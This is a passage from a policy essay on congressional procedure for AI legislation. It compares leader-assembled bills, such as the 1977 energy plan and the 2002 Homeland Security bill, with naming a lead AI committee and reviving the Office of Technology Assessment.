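### Deadlines and bills that leaders assemble

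The Speaker usually sets time limits for additional committees, but the FRONTIER Act waited in its primary committee, Energy and Commerce. A deadline for that committee would have addressed the delay more directly. Jeffries could set one in January without changing the rules, if he is willing to pressure the committee's chair.

In 1977, Speaker Tip O'Neill divided President Carter's energy plan among five standing committees and told them to finish by mid-July. A temporary committee of 40 members, most of them from those committees, then combined their work and could propose amendments on the floor. The House passed the result by 244 to 177 on August 5, a little over three months after Carter announced the plan.

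The Senate split the plan up again, and Congress did not finish the legislation until October 1978. A dispute over natural gas prices caused much of the delay. O'Neill's arrangement had coordinated the House committees, but it could not settle that dispute in the Senate.

House leaders used a similar method to create the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. Twelve committees sent recommendations to a temporary panel led by Majority Leader Dick Armey. The House passed the bill in late July, about a month after its introduction. President Bush wanted the department, and most members agreed that the September 11 attacks called for a major response. Jeffries and Schumer would have to negotiate with a president who prefers voluntary measures for AI.

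These examples still suggest that having leaders assemble a bill is a more promising way to pass legislation in 2027 than creating an AI committee. Leaders could start immediately, and the existing chairs would keep their jurisdictions. FedScoop reported that in September ten House members from both parties asked Mike Johnson and Jeffries to work with the committees on AI safeguards. They pointed out that members had already written dozens of bipartisan bills.

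In 2024, Schumer asked committee chairs to report AI legislation, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. The bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved that July never got a floor vote. A more forceful effort would need agreed deadlines and a promise of floor time, which only party leaders can provide.

The main drawback is that a few people could write the final bill in private. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports criticism of the House Democrats' AI commission. Jeffries has said the commission's framework should help Congress act. An analysis of campaign records found that its five members had received unusually large support from AI-linked political groups, executives and investors. The analysis doesn't show that donors shaped the commission's proposals, but a public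 markup would let members with different supporters question the text and force votes on changes.

### Naming a lead committee and hiring experts

The House could also add AI to one committee's list of subjects. Naming Energy and Commerce would strengthen its claim to be the primary committee for AI bills and might reduce disputes with Science or Judiciary. The change would make little difference to a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which already went to Energy and Commerce as the primary committee. The new rule could include chip exports, but Foreign Affairs would have good reason to resist.

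The Senate would gain even less from naming Commerce as its AI committee, because Commerce already received both bills with a 10^26 compute threshold. Formally changing the Senate's rules is also difficult, because ending debate on a rules change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. Referring individual bills to both Commerce and Banking would normally take unanimous consent.

Hiring more technical staff would be easier, because no committee would lose power. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995, when Newt Gingrich was Speaker. The office began work in 1974 and produced about 750 studies. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from both chambers oversaw it. Congress did not repeal the law that created the office, so it could restart the office by funding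 it again.

The office could help House Foreign Affairs estimate what models a Chinese company could train with a shipment of chips, and help Senate Commerce judge whether a compute threshold still covered the right models. Both committees could use the same analysis without sharing jurisdiction. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, already has a technology assessment team, so a revived office might duplicate some of its work, and expanding that team could be faster.

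Better staff would also make investigations less dependent on what companies choose to explain. They could tell members which logs to request after an incident like the Hugging Face attack and help them understand the answers. But a committee would still need to issue a subpoena if the company refused the request.
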